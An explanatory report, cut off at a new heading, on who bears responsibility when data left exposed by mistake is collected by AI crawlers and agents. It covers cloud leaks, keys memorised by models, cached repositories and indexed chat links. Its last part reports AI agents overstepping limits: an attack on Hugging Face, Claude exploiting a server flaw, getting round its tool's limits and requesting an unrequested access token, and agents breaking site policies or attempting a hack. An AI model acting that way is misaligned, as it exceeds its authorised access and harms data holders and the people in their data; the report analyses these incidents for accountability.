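# Data Left Publicly Accessible by Mistake and Collected by AI Crawlers and Agents: Who Is Responsible

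## What is data that anyone can reach but nobody meant to publish?

Organisations keep a great deal of data on servers connected to the internet, and some of those servers let anyone access data that the organisation never meant to publish. This unintended exposure may come from a wrong setting in a storage service, a draft at a web address that outsiders can guess, or a database with no password. Criminals and security researchers have searched for exposed data for many years. AI companies now run programs that fetch web pages in very large numbers to train models, answer users' questions and carry out tasks, and these programs also collect exposed data. The organisation and the AI company can then each blame the other, and hacking law, privacy law and disclosure rules are all relevant to deciding who is responsible.

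Three parties matter in every such case. The data holder is the organisation that stores the data and controls the server where visitors can reach it. The collecting firm is the AI company whose program retrieved the data. The data subject is a person the data is about, such as a customer or patient, who usually had no say in how the holder set up its server. These terms describe roles in an incident, so an AI company can also be a data holder, as several below are.

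### One web request

A web request is an exchange between two programs. The visitor's program, which may be a browser or an automated tool, sends a message requesting whatever is at a given address. Depending on how the data holder has set it up, the server may or may not check who sent the request before it replies.

If the server makes no check, it normally sends the data with the code 200, which means that the request succeeded. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the technical standard for these exchanges, defines separate codes for refusals. Code 401 means that the request lacked valid credentials, such as a password or key, and the server has to say what kind it would accept. Code 403 means that the server understood the request but will not fulfil it. Code 404 usually means that nothing is at the address, but the standard also lets a server send it to hide the existence of something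 forbidden. In an example from Mozilla's *401 Unauthorized*, a reference page for web developers, a program requests a site's "admin" page without credentials, and the server replies with a 401 and a line stating that it requires an access token, a string of characters that serves as a credential. Sites built for people often send a login page instead, typically by redirecting the browser to a different address.

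A web server's successful reply doesn't show whether the data holder wanted this visitor to have the data. The server sends the same status code, 200, for a press release and a payroll file. A person who opened the payroll file would probably notice that something was wrong, but a program copying a million pages a day won't detect the problem unless someone built it to check.

NIST, the US standards institute, most often defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, frequently as a condition of access. Authorisation is a separate check on what that visitor may do, and either check can fail while the other works. For example, a server authenticates an employee by checking their password, then checks whether that employee is authorised to open the payroll file.

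"Authorisation" also has two meanings that people confuse. NIST's glossary entry for *authorization* includes both a right or permission that someone grants and the process of granting or denying a particular request. Usually the two agree, because the server's settings carry out what the owner decided. In an unintended exposure, the server grants a request without the owner having given permission. The visitor is then authorised in the second sense but not the first, and much of the legal argument is about that difference.

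### How private data ends up in the open

Cloud storage is the clearest example. Amazon, Microsoft and others rent out containers for files, called buckets, and the customer chooses who can read each one. If someone makes a bucket public, anyone with a file's address can read it. In November 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *Tigerfish Exposed Police Transcripts in a Public S3 Bucket* that the company Tigerfish had left police interview transcripts and body-camera footage in a public bucket on Amazon's S3 service.

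A month earlier, researchers at the security outlet Cybernews had found the same kind of mistake at 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. The company's storage bucket on Microsoft's Azure cloud was publicly accessible. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes. Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, including home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed in themselves. More than 26,000 ZIP archives held further conversations and their attached files.

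Some logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The people in those logs had written to the manufacturer, and probably few of them had heard of the company storing their messages. Data subjects often have no direct dealings with the company that holds their data.

The files went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai. Cybernews could not be certain why the bucket was open, though its researchers thought an accident likely. They found no evidence that malicious actors had accessed or downloaded anything, but they could have missed it, because outsiders would not normally have the logs that show who else has accessed a bucket.

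Mistakes in data interfaces are less visible. An application programming interface, or API, is an address at which one program requests data from another; a phone app calls it in the background, where ordinary users never see it. Developers sometimes put the login in the app but forget to put a check on the server, so anyone who finds the interface, documented or not, can request data from it without using the app. IntelFusions' *Logistics platform left fleet data and passwords exposed* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found this flaw at an unnamed logistics platform. Requests without any token returned vehicle locations, shipment records and billing data from across the platform's business customers. A second open interface returned 1,671 user accounts with their passwords in plain text, and the researchers confirmed that the passwords worked.

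Keys, which are passwords for programs, leak in a similar way. A visitor's browser receives all of a web page's code, so anyone who opens the page source can read a key that a developer wrote into it. Keys are also exposed in code that developers post on sharing sites such as GitHub. A leaked key is a small piece of data, but the harm comes from whatever it gives access to. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that researchers at the security firm Permiso posted an Amazon cloud key on GitHub as an experiment and logged what happened. Within minutes, someone was using the key to run a service selling AI sex chats.

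Development teams also keep test copies of their systems, sometimes with real records in them, and tend to guard these less closely than the live version. In 2025, the app maker Vyro AI left open a server that held logs from both its live and development systems, including tokens that could have let a stranger take over user accounts. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* adds that search engines had indexed the database as early as February, which would mean it was exposed for months before researchers reported it.

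Share links are an odder case because the user did mean to show the data to someone. A service creates a special address for one document or conversation, the user sends it to a friend, and the server lets in anyone who has the address. Something meant for one reader is then, in effect, a public web page. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* mentions that search engines indexed conversations that users of major chatbots had shared this way, and that the companies later switched the features off.

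### The budget forecast at a predictable address

The best-documented exposure of recent years involved no personal data. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the United Kingdom's independent fiscal forecaster, publishes its *Economic and fiscal outlook* when the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech, because the document reveals the Budget's measures and can move markets. On 26 November 2025, outsiders were reading it about an hour before the speech began. In introducing its *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025), the OBR wrote that it had "inadvertently made it possible" to access the document too early.

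No page linked to the file, but its address followed what the inquiry report called a "clear pattern of addresses" (BBC, 2025): an earlier edition's file name ended in "Oct_2024" and the new one's in "November_2025". BBC journalists were among those who opened it by guessing the address. The staff had known that this was possible. According to the inquiry report, as quoted in The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*, they had assumed that the protections in WordPress, the software behind the site, would block anyone who tried the address too early.

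WordPress can do that, but two settings prevented it here. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained how in February 2026, in *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook*. The OBR used an add-on called Download Monitor, which by default hides a file's real location and can hold back a download until a set time. It also makes people download PDFs instead of reading them in the browser. An option called "Redirect to file" avoids this by sending visitors straight to the file, but the add-on's documentation warns that this exposes the file's actual address. Somebody had switched the option on, perhaps years before, and it required making the whole upload folder publicly readable. From then on, any document was public as soon as the web developer uploaded it, regardless of its scheduled publication time.

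At least one visitor was trying to open the file before it existed. The NCSC counted 534 failed requests from that period, the first on the afternoon before the Budget. Of these, 520 carried the same unusual software label and came from four network addresses at a single internet provider, 60 to 90 seconds apart except for two breaks of several hours. The NCSC thought it highly likely that these requests were automated. The first full download, at 11:35:17, came from one of the four addresses. Reuters was sending out figures from the document by 11:41.

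The file was hard to withdraw. Staff switched on password protection for the whole site just after noon, but this does not seem to have stopped the downloads. The web developer renamed the file at 12:07, yet 1,869 further requests still returned full copies, probably because of caching. Cloudflare, a company that keeps copies of web pages on machines around the world so that busy sites stay fast, served the last of its copies after four in the afternoon. The OBR's web host had the contract with Cloudflare, not the OBR itself. "The organisation that controls the server" therefore slightly overstates the control held by a data holder that rents its website from one company, which in turn hires another.

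The inquiry had counted 43 early downloads, but the NCSC found at least 24,701 using the caching company's logs. The OBR did not own those logs and had to request them through its host. The NCSC also found 16 early requests for the March 2025 forecast, where the inquiry had found one. No logs survived for still older editions. These undercounts are a reason to be cautious about claims that nobody appears to have accessed an exposed database, at 302.ai or elsewhere.

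Both investigations found no sign of hostile cyber activity. The OBR's chair still resigned, and the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* records that its forecasts are now published on the central government website.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Of the 22,347 full copies downloaded before the Chancellor sat down, the NCSC attributed 984 to automated services, such as those that generate a preview when someone pastes a link into WhatsApp or save copies for search engines and archives. None of these downloads required AI, but AI companies' programs request files from servers in the same way. There are three kinds of these programs.

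A crawler discovers pages by following links and copies them in bulk for a search index or a training set. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page when a chatbot user's request requires it. Google says these fetchers typically make a single request on a user's behalf. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps, including which sites to visit and what to request there. In March 2026, Google announced an agent called Google-Agent, which is meant to "navigate the web and perform actions upon user request". Fetchers and agents are not always distinct, and Google lists Google-Agent among its user-triggered fetchers.

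Crawlers, fetchers and agents differ in which exposed data they can come across. A crawler mostly follows links, so it may miss a forgotten file for years. A fetcher retrieves pages to answer a user's question. An agent can guess this year's address from last year's, as the BBC's journalists did, and can also fill in a form or open an account along the way. Such agents are behind the incidents that came to light in 2026.

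The data holder may have trouble telling the three apart, or telling any of them from a person. Each request carries a label naming the software that sent it, but the NCSC notes that servers do not verify the label and a sender can put anything there.

### Five degrees of barrier

How blameworthy a collection looks depends heavily on how much stood between the visitor and the data. The possibilities fall into five degrees:

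1. An open, linked page. Anyone following links will arrive at it, and nothing asks them to stay away.
2. An unlinked but unprotected address. The server gives the data to whoever asks, but a visitor has to know or guess where to ask. The OBR's forecast belongs here, and so do the logistics platform's interfaces and, as far as the published facts go, the 302.ai bucket.
3. A page carrying a request not to crawl or index it, through a robots.txt file or a noindex instruction. The server still gives the data to anyone, including programs that ignore the request.
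4. Data behind a step that any visitor can complete, such as a click to accept terms or a token that the server issues automatically to all comers.
5. Data behind authentication, or data that a visitor can reach only through a software flaw. Logging in with one of the logistics platform's leaked passwords would count. So would SQL injection, in which a visitor hides a database command inside a web address and a carelessly written server runs it.

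The degree depends on how the server behaves, not on how the holder believes it behaves. The OBR's staff thought their draft was behind authentication, at degree 5, but it was at degree 2. The degree can also change without anyone changing the server. Once a search engine lists an unlinked address, as happened to Vyro AI's database, the data is in practice on a linked page.

The main change from degree 2 to degree 4 is that the holder's wishes become more visible. The degrees are not strictly ordered by how hard the data is to reach. A share link with a long random string is nearly impossible to guess, whereas a page with a noindex instruction may be one click from the home page. Even the long random string offers less protection than it seems to, because addresses leak. They are stored in bookmark lists and in the logs of every machine that passes them along, and *HTTP Semantics* warns that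 they are "intended to be shared, not secured".

Degree 4 is the hardest to define, as two cases from January 2026 show. Bondu, which makes an AI-enabled stuffed toy, had a web console holding more than 50,000 logs of children's chats with it. The console required a login but accepted any Gmail account, according to the OECD monitor's incident entry *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). The server authenticated visitors but did not check whether they were authorised to see the logs. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the researchers who found the flaw said they had not needed to hack anything and had just logged in. Bondu closed the console quickly and found no misuse by anyone else.

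The other case is Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app by the developer Codeway that stored its data on Firebase, Google's ready-made back end for apps. As 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains, Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this app authenticated users could access the stored conversations. A researcher who goes by Harry reported having access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes the error as well known and documented. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, Harry found the same weakness in 103 of 200 iPhone apps, and Codeway reportedly fixed its own apps within hours of hearing about it.

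Both cases fit better at degree 4, although a login that admits everybody is itself a software flaw and could fairly be classed as degree 5. The visitor does nothing unusual in either case. The server offers a step, the visitor completes it as designed, and the server returns the data, whereas SQL injection works only because the visitor sends input the server was never meant to accept. But a stranger who signs in to a toy company's console has had more of a hint to stop than one who opens an unlisted PDF, and an AI agent that creates an account because its task seems to call for one has had the same hint.

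Responsibility is least disputed at the two ends of the scale. At degree 1 the holder has in effect published the data, by mistake or not, and the complaint against a crawler that copied it is mostly about privacy. At degree 5 the visitor used someone else's credential or made the server misbehave, so the fact that the data was left accessible is no longer much of an excuse. At degrees 2 to 4 both sides have plausible arguments. The collecting firm can argue that the server answered every request as its owner had configured it to, and that a program cannot know what the owner intended. The data holder can answer that it never invited anyone and, at degrees 3 and 4, that it had put up a notice or an access control, however weak.

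## How does exposed data end up in training sets, search answers and chatbots?

Most crawlers cannot find a file at an unlinked address until that address appears somewhere they look. Search engines do not learn of new addresses automatically, as Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* points out. A site's owner can submit addresses to them, for instance in a sitemap, a file listing the site's pages. A crawler can also find an address on someone else's page, such as a forum post by a person who did not realise the link led to anything private.

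The crawler then requests the file, the server sends it, and whoever runs the crawler has a copy. If the copy goes into a web archive, AI developers may train models on it. If it goes into a search engine's index, chatbots that search the web can quote from it. Fixing the server afterwards doesn't remove either copy, and an archive can keep a page for years. The OBR had a mild version of this problem when its web developer renamed the leaked forecast and Cloudflare kept serving old copies for about four hours.

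### From a web page to a training set

Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and gives the results away. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of them was built: DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images from April 2023. Its curators took Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the address of each image, along with the alt text that sites attach for people who cannot see the picture. They successfully downloaded 16.8 billion of the images. They then filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material and used a face detector to mark faces for blurring, which was the only filter aimed at privacy. They also removed images that appear in standard tests, leaving 12.8 billion.

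CommonPool's curators published a table of image addresses and captions, without the images. Each user who wants the images runs a script that downloads them again from the original sites. When Hong and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face, which hosts the table, had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller versions.

This arrangement gives a data holder some protection, because an image can't be downloaded once it is gone from the original site. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4% of the links in their sample failed, though all of them had worked two years earlier. About a third of these failures were dead links, and in 19% of them the site refused permission. One site that supplied 0.4% of the whole set now shows a login page. The researchers could not tell whether the login was there when the curators collected the images. If the site added it later,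 it stops only new downloads, so earlier users may still have the pictures, and the captions are still available to everyone.

The table also makes it easy for each party to blame another. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an older dataset built the same way. One of its creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the creators "are not hosting any of these images". The reply was accurate but did little to help the patient. Companies trained the well-known image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney on parts of LAION-5B. It is unclear whether any commercial model used CommonPool, because companies often do not disclose their training data.

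### Working keys in Common Crawl

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search for leaked keys in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. Truffle Security, the vendor of the key-finding program TruffleHog, ran the program over the whole archive. TruffleHog tries each suspected key on the service it seems to belong to, and the company counted only the keys that worked.

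It found 11,908 working keys and passwords, of 219 types, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Nearly 1,500 of the keys were for Mailchimp, a mass-email service. Developers had written them into the code of web pages, and a criminal could have used them for phishing.

The study's title overstates what the scan found. Truffle had no access to the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, or of any other firm that keeps its data private. Developers usually filter Common Crawl before training on it, so some of the keys may have been removed. Even a working key can give access to almost nothing of value. The study does not report a model giving out any of the 11,908 keys. Leon's main worry was instead that models trained on such pages learn to write keys into code themselves.

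Truffle could not realistically write to some 12,000 website owners, many of whom would not have known what a key was. Instead, it contacted the companies whose customers were most affected, and they revoked or replaced several thousand keys. Leon argues that Common Crawl should not have to remove secrets, because developers put them on pages that Common Crawl does not control.

That is a fair defence of a small nonprofit, but a weaker one of a large AI company. The whole scan took 20 high-performance servers, far fewer than such a company uses to train a model. The company would not need to test the keys either, since it could delete every string that looks like one from its training data. This would also remove some harmless example code, but that seems a small loss.

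### What the filters miss

Personal data is harder to remove than keys because it has no standard format. Hong and colleagues, mostly university researchers, audited a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries, a thousandth of the set. They used software to extract text from the images, then ran that text and the captions through Microsoft's Presidio, which flags possible personal information. Presidio often flagged random digits as account or identity numbers, so the researchers checked flagged items by eye before counting them.

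The researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. A keyword search for résumés returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake, and the researchers could match 168 to a real person with a public profile, usually on LinkedIn. Scaled up to the full set, that gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumé images. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile. Several of the 168 included government identity numbers, disabilities or criminal records, and some contained other people's details, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth.

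The face filter did better, but a test by Hong and colleagues suggests that it still misses faces in 100 to 119 million of the set's 12.8 billion images. They compared it with a commercial face detector from Amazon on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Amazon's detector found a face and CommonPool's found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854. Most of the missed faces are tiny, under 400 square pixels, and would be hard to recognise. Anyone downloading the set can also switch off the blurring.

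No one knows how much of this material was exposed by mistake. People post their résumés on purpose, and the researchers could not tell whether many of the identity documents had been leaked or uploaded by their owners. The places where the résumés were found suggest that the people in them had lost track of the copies. Of the 168 résumés, 54 came from bing.net, a domain belonging to Microsoft's search engine, 53 from Pinterest's image server and 27 from SlideShare's. Deleting the original would not necessarily have removed any of these copies.

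### How a model memorises a key

Most training text leaves no recoverable copy in the model, but random strings can be an exception because of how training works. A language model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. For ordinary prose, the model can make many of these predictions from general patterns in the language.

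A model cannot predict a random key from general patterns in text. If a key has 40 characters and each could be any of 64, there are 64^40 possible keys, or about 10^72, so a model that has not stored the right one has practically no chance of producing it. Training can improve the prediction only by encoding that particular string in the model's parameters, which researchers call memorisation. If someone later gives the model the text that preceded the key, it may continue with the key itself.

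A model usually won't memorize a string that appears only once in its training data. Repetition makes memorization much more likely, and 63% of the keys Truffle found were on more than one page. One key, for a service that rates how walkable neighbourhoods are, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Developers often delete duplicate pages before training, but this helps less when the same key is on pages that otherwise differ.

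Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers extracted memorised text, including personal information, from ChatGPT, and more than a thousand training images from image generators. They also cite a finding that removing some personal information from a training set may lead a model to memorise more of what remains, which complicates the case for filtering. They note, however, that a model trained on personal data will not necessarily leak it.

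### Copilot and the repositories that had gone private

A chatbot connected to a search engine can repeat exposed data without having memorised it. The chatbot sends a query to the search engine and adds text from the matching pages to the model's input, along with the user's question. The text may come from the live page or from the search engine's stored copy, known as a cache.

In 2024, Lasso, a company that sells security products for AI systems, investigated a rumour that OpenAI was training on private code from GitHub, where owners can make their code repositories public or private. According to Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the repository in the rumour had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had indexed it. ChatGPT, which used Bing for its searches, could name the repository but made up plausible contents. The researchers then found that Bing had also indexed one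 of Lasso's own repositories, which someone had briefly made public by mistake. ChatGPT could not produce that repository's contents, but Microsoft's Copilot could.

To see how common this was, the researchers listed the repositories that organisations had made public at any point in 2024, then searched Bing for cached pages from those that now returned a 404 error. They recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft itself. The material included more than 300 private keys and tokens.

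The researchers got these numbers from Bing's cache, not by asking Copilot about each repository. Lasso describes Copilot returning contents from only two repositories, Lasso's own and one that GitHub had removed. Copilot could probably reach many of the others, but the study did not test this. A 404 error also does not distinguish private repositories from deleted ones, and some owners had presumably published their code on purpose and later changed their minds. So 20,580 is an upper limit on the accidental exposures among the recovered repositories, and the real number could be much lower.

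Microsoft's response is perhaps the more important part. Lasso notified the company in November 2024, and Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable. It did remove the links to cached pages from Bing's results, and by January 2025 it had restricted public access to the cache, according to a press release from Lasso (2025). On 14 January, after the fix, the researchers asked Copilot about the repository that GitHub had removed, and it still returned the code. People could no longer open the cached copy, but Microsoft's chatbot could open it for them. A data holder in this position has closed its own server and can do little more than replace its keys and ask Microsoft to act. (What each side owes the other at that point is the subject of a later section.)

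### When the AI company is the data holder

AI companies have also exposed chatbot conversations for which users had created share links. Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2023 that Google's search engine was listing shared conversations from its chatbot Bard about a week after Google launched the sharing feature, because Bard's robots.txt file did not block them. Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google Search, said Google had not intended the conversations to be listed.

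Users had the most warning in OpenAI's case, in the summer of 2025. Users sharing a ChatGPT conversation could choose to make it "discoverable", and a notice explained that it might then appear in search results. People chose the option anyway, sometimes for very personal conversations. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, gave an early count of more than 4,500 indexed conversations. A year later, Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, put the number at almost 100,000. OpenAI withdrew the option within days of the press coverage and said it was working to remove the conversations from search engines. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to".

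Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, used the episode to promote its chatbot Grok. Within weeks it emerged that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's users had only pressed a share button. This created a page on Grok's website that search engines could list, but users saw no notice of this. Nolan adds that the conversations included medical questions and at least one password, and that two users contacted by Forbes had not known theirs were public. xAI did not reply to Forbes and did not immediately reply to Fortune.

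Martin (2025), in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*, reported in September that Google had indexed just under 600 shared Claude conversations, even though Anthropic had used its robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to fetch them. Anthropic also kept users' uploaded files off the shared pages, although Claude's replies sometimes quoted from them. Like xAI, it gave users no warning about search engines. Anthropic said the conversations were visible only because users had posted the links online. One user Martin interviewed denied doing so. Both accounts could be true, since someone who receives a link can also post it.

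It happened again ten months later, in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a Google search limited to Claude's share addresses returned at least 200 conversations, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* (2026). Bing still gave "about 612 results" when WIRED checked. The number of people affected is unknown, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) notes. Users had pressed a button that created a snapshot of the conversation at its own address. Claude had correctly told them that "anyone with the link" could view it, but not that the link might appear in search results.

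### Why the block failed

A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to fetch a page, but this doesn't ask search engines not to list it. If Google finds a blocked page's address on another site, it can list the address without opening the page or copying any of its text. If the page is a Claude conversation, someone who clicks on the result opens the live conversation on Claude's own server.

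A site has to use noindex to keep a page out of search results, either in the page's code or in the headers the server sends with it. WIRED examined a sample of the shared pages and found no noindex tag. But Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026) found on 27 July that the server was sending a header with the same effect. WIRED may have looked only at the pages' code, or Anthropic may have added the header after the story broke. Search Engine Journal could not establish when the header first appeared.

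Either way, Google could not act on the header while the robots.txt block was in place, because a crawler that obeys the block never requests the page or receives the header. Anthropic was using both controls by 27 July at the latest, a well-known mistake that Google's documentation warns about. Anthropic also had a clear sign in September 2025 that its robots.txt file was not enough.

Anthropic did not present Google's indexing of shared Claude chats as a mistake. In the same statement to several outlets, which Horne (2026) prints in full in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, it said that it gives search engines no lists of shared chats, and that nobody can guess or find a link unless a user passes it on. Belfiore (2026), in *Anthropic assume l'indexation de vos conversations Claude par Google*, observed that the company described a system working as designed and mentioned no technical fix. Google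 replied that site owners decide which pages are public and that it always respects their instructions.

Each statement is defensible on its own, but together they leave all the responsibility with the user, the only party that could not change the robots.txt file or the headers. The claim that nobody can guess the links is probably true, but guessing is only one of the two ways a stranger might find them.

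The results disappeared from Google within a couple of days. TechSpot inferred that Anthropic had removed them with Google's tools for site owners. Nolan found that many of the conversations still opened for anyone with the link. People had also already saved and shared copies. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* points out that removing a page from Google does not remove it from other search engines. Claude's "artifacts", the documents and small apps that users make with it, have their own share links. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that some artifacts were still on Google after the conversations had gone, including business plans and a planning document for a clinical trial.

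Anthropic's advice to users is now much blunter. Its help page, *Public links for shared chats*, tells them to treat a public link as public and warns that switching off a link does not delete copies others have made. It also states that every shared page carries a noindex instruction, which will work as long as robots.txt lets search engines read it. Business customers on Team and Enterprise plans cannot create public links.

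### How much harm has followed?

None of these studies measured how often exposed data has harmed someone through an AI system. Truffle counted keys in an archive, Hong and colleagues counted documents in a training set, and Lasso counted repositories in a cache. None of them traced a record to a person who misused it. Lasso's press release says that some of the credentials it found gave access to company systems, but it cites no case of a criminal getting one from Copilot.

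Whether the shared conversations caused harm depends on what counts as harm. The OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, treats the exposure of sensitive data as a harm in itself. That is reasonable for someone whose health problems became searchable under their own name, but less informative about theft or fraud. Reddit users said they had seen cryptocurrency wallet details and social security numbers, and the news site ZDNet found conversations that could have had legal or financial consequences for the people in them, according to Horne. Neither reported that anyone had lost money.

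Such cases would be hard to count even if they were common, because a company's records would normally look the same whether a thief got its key from a chatbot or found it on GitHub.

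## What did AI agents retrieve in the cases disclosed in 2026?

Agents can leave better evidence than crawlers, because the company running an agent can record each step it takes. In 2026 AI companies began searching those records for misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most capable models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts CommonPool's table. Several rivals soon made similar disclosures. Further reviews by the companies and outsiders found many smaller cases. In a typical case, an agent doing an ordinary research task got data from a website in a way that nobody had asked for.

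The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a break-in. The smaller cases are more useful for deciding who is responsible, because in most of them somebody said the data was public anyway.

### Georgia's election dashboard

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts unintended actions by its model Claude into four groups. In the first, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the second, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In another, it used outside web services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. In the remaining group, it worked around a restriction to reach data "gated by a token or a fee".

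Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. One of these cases seems to have become public on 25 October, when Axios reported that Claude had accessed election data from the state of Georgia. Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, connected it to a passage in Anthropic's report about a researcher who had used Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project that needed public data from an unnamed agency's website. Officials had not said when Claude accessed the data, but Mythos 5 only came out in June.

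If Wickert and Groves have matched the right passage, the researcher had set Claude to collect public data from a government website, so some coverage was slightly misleading in saying that Claude accessed the data without being prompted. Claude did request the token that the dashboard's server required to answer queries, which nobody had asked it to do.

Claude took only aggregate counts, totals with no individual records. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) calls them vote counts, but they may have been counts of voters, because Anthropic said they could be derived from voter data that the state sells. A list of voters can show how many people registered or turned out, but not whom they voted for. Anthropic and the state agree that Claude did not enter the voter registration system or change any records. WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says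 AI bot had no access to sensitive* (2026) reports that Andy Green, a cybersecurity professor at Kennesaw State University, looked at the website and saw no sign that sensitive information was accessible.

Accounts differ on whether the agent bypassed a paywall. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Without being asked to, the model requested a token", and added that the dashboard held information for which people normally pay a fee. Axios described this as bypassing a paywall. Georgia's Secretary of State's office, which runs the website, objected the next day. Brad Raffensperger, the Secretary of State, said that "accessing public information is not a hack". His office said that the information was on its free public Data Hub, and that Anthropic had confirmed to it that the agent had not bypassed a paywall.

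Anthropic told Wickert and Groves that the fee applies to the underlying voter data, from which anyone could work out the counts. This could reconcile the accounts, since Georgia may charge for its voter list but not for the totals. Claude would then have retrieved free totals that could also be worked out from the paid list. This explanation fits less well with the statement to Axios that the dashboard itself contained the information that normally requires a fee.

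It also doesn't explain the token. Many public dashboards issue one to every visitor's browser in the background. If Georgia's did so, the data was at degree 4, behind a step that anyone could complete. If the state meant tokens only for paying customers but the server gave one to anybody who asked, the degree would be the same, though Claude would have had more reason to stop. Degree 5 would require a borrowed credential or a software flaw, and Anthropic and the state mentioned neither in their statements, so degree 4 seems the best classification. If the same totals were also on an open page, as the state's account suggests, the information was available at degree 1.

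A firm that collects data would normally argue that it was open to everyone, and the data holder would argue that it was restricted. Here, the firm described a restriction that the holder said did not exist. Each side had a reason to favor its own account. Georgia was about to vote in the midterm elections, and Raffensperger ended his account to WSB-TV by telling people that elections were secure and that they should vote. Anthropic was reporting on whether its model did things nobody had asked for, which can be a fault in the model even if the website's owner doesn't mind.

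The state's reaction is some evidence for its version. Its spokesman, Robert Sinners, said there was "zero reason to make any changes" to the public website. An agency that discovered it was giving away a product it sells would probably want to change something. If the state is right, the Georgia case wasn't an unintended exposure, because the state meant everyone to have the data.

### The SEC and the Census Bureau

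A month before the Georgia case became public, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. According to MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the agents had accessed publicly available information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. Both agencies intentionally publish large amounts of data.

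OpenAI did not describe the exact tasks. It said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents read public web pages to answer questions and often chose government sites as authoritative sources. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the review concerned agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation", so the agents were probably being trained or tested rather than working for customers.

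OpenAI said it had found no sign that its agents used the SEC's credentials, got into accounts, reached nonpublic information or changed the agency's data, and no evidence of a vulnerability. If so, the data was at degree 1, or at degree 2 if an agent requested addresses that no page linked to. In MPR News's report, OpenAI gives no such detail about the Census Bureau and describes what agents retrieved there as little more than "data". MPR News quotes neither agency, so the classification of both cases depends on OpenAI's review of its own agents.

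It is also unclear what was unexpected about reading public information. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* adds "after going rogue", but the article describes access to public data. Sending far too many requests or ignoring a site's rules on automated use might count as misbehaviour, even if an agent reads only public pages.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, also found roughly similar activity on government sites, including those of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states, among them California and Texas. Transluce said the models were "using sites in unintended ways and sometimes violating explicit usage policies". A usage policy works much like the requests at degree 3. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI. Its findings may also overlap with the cases OpenAI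 disclosed, because the Census Bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI tried a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its site or databases.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

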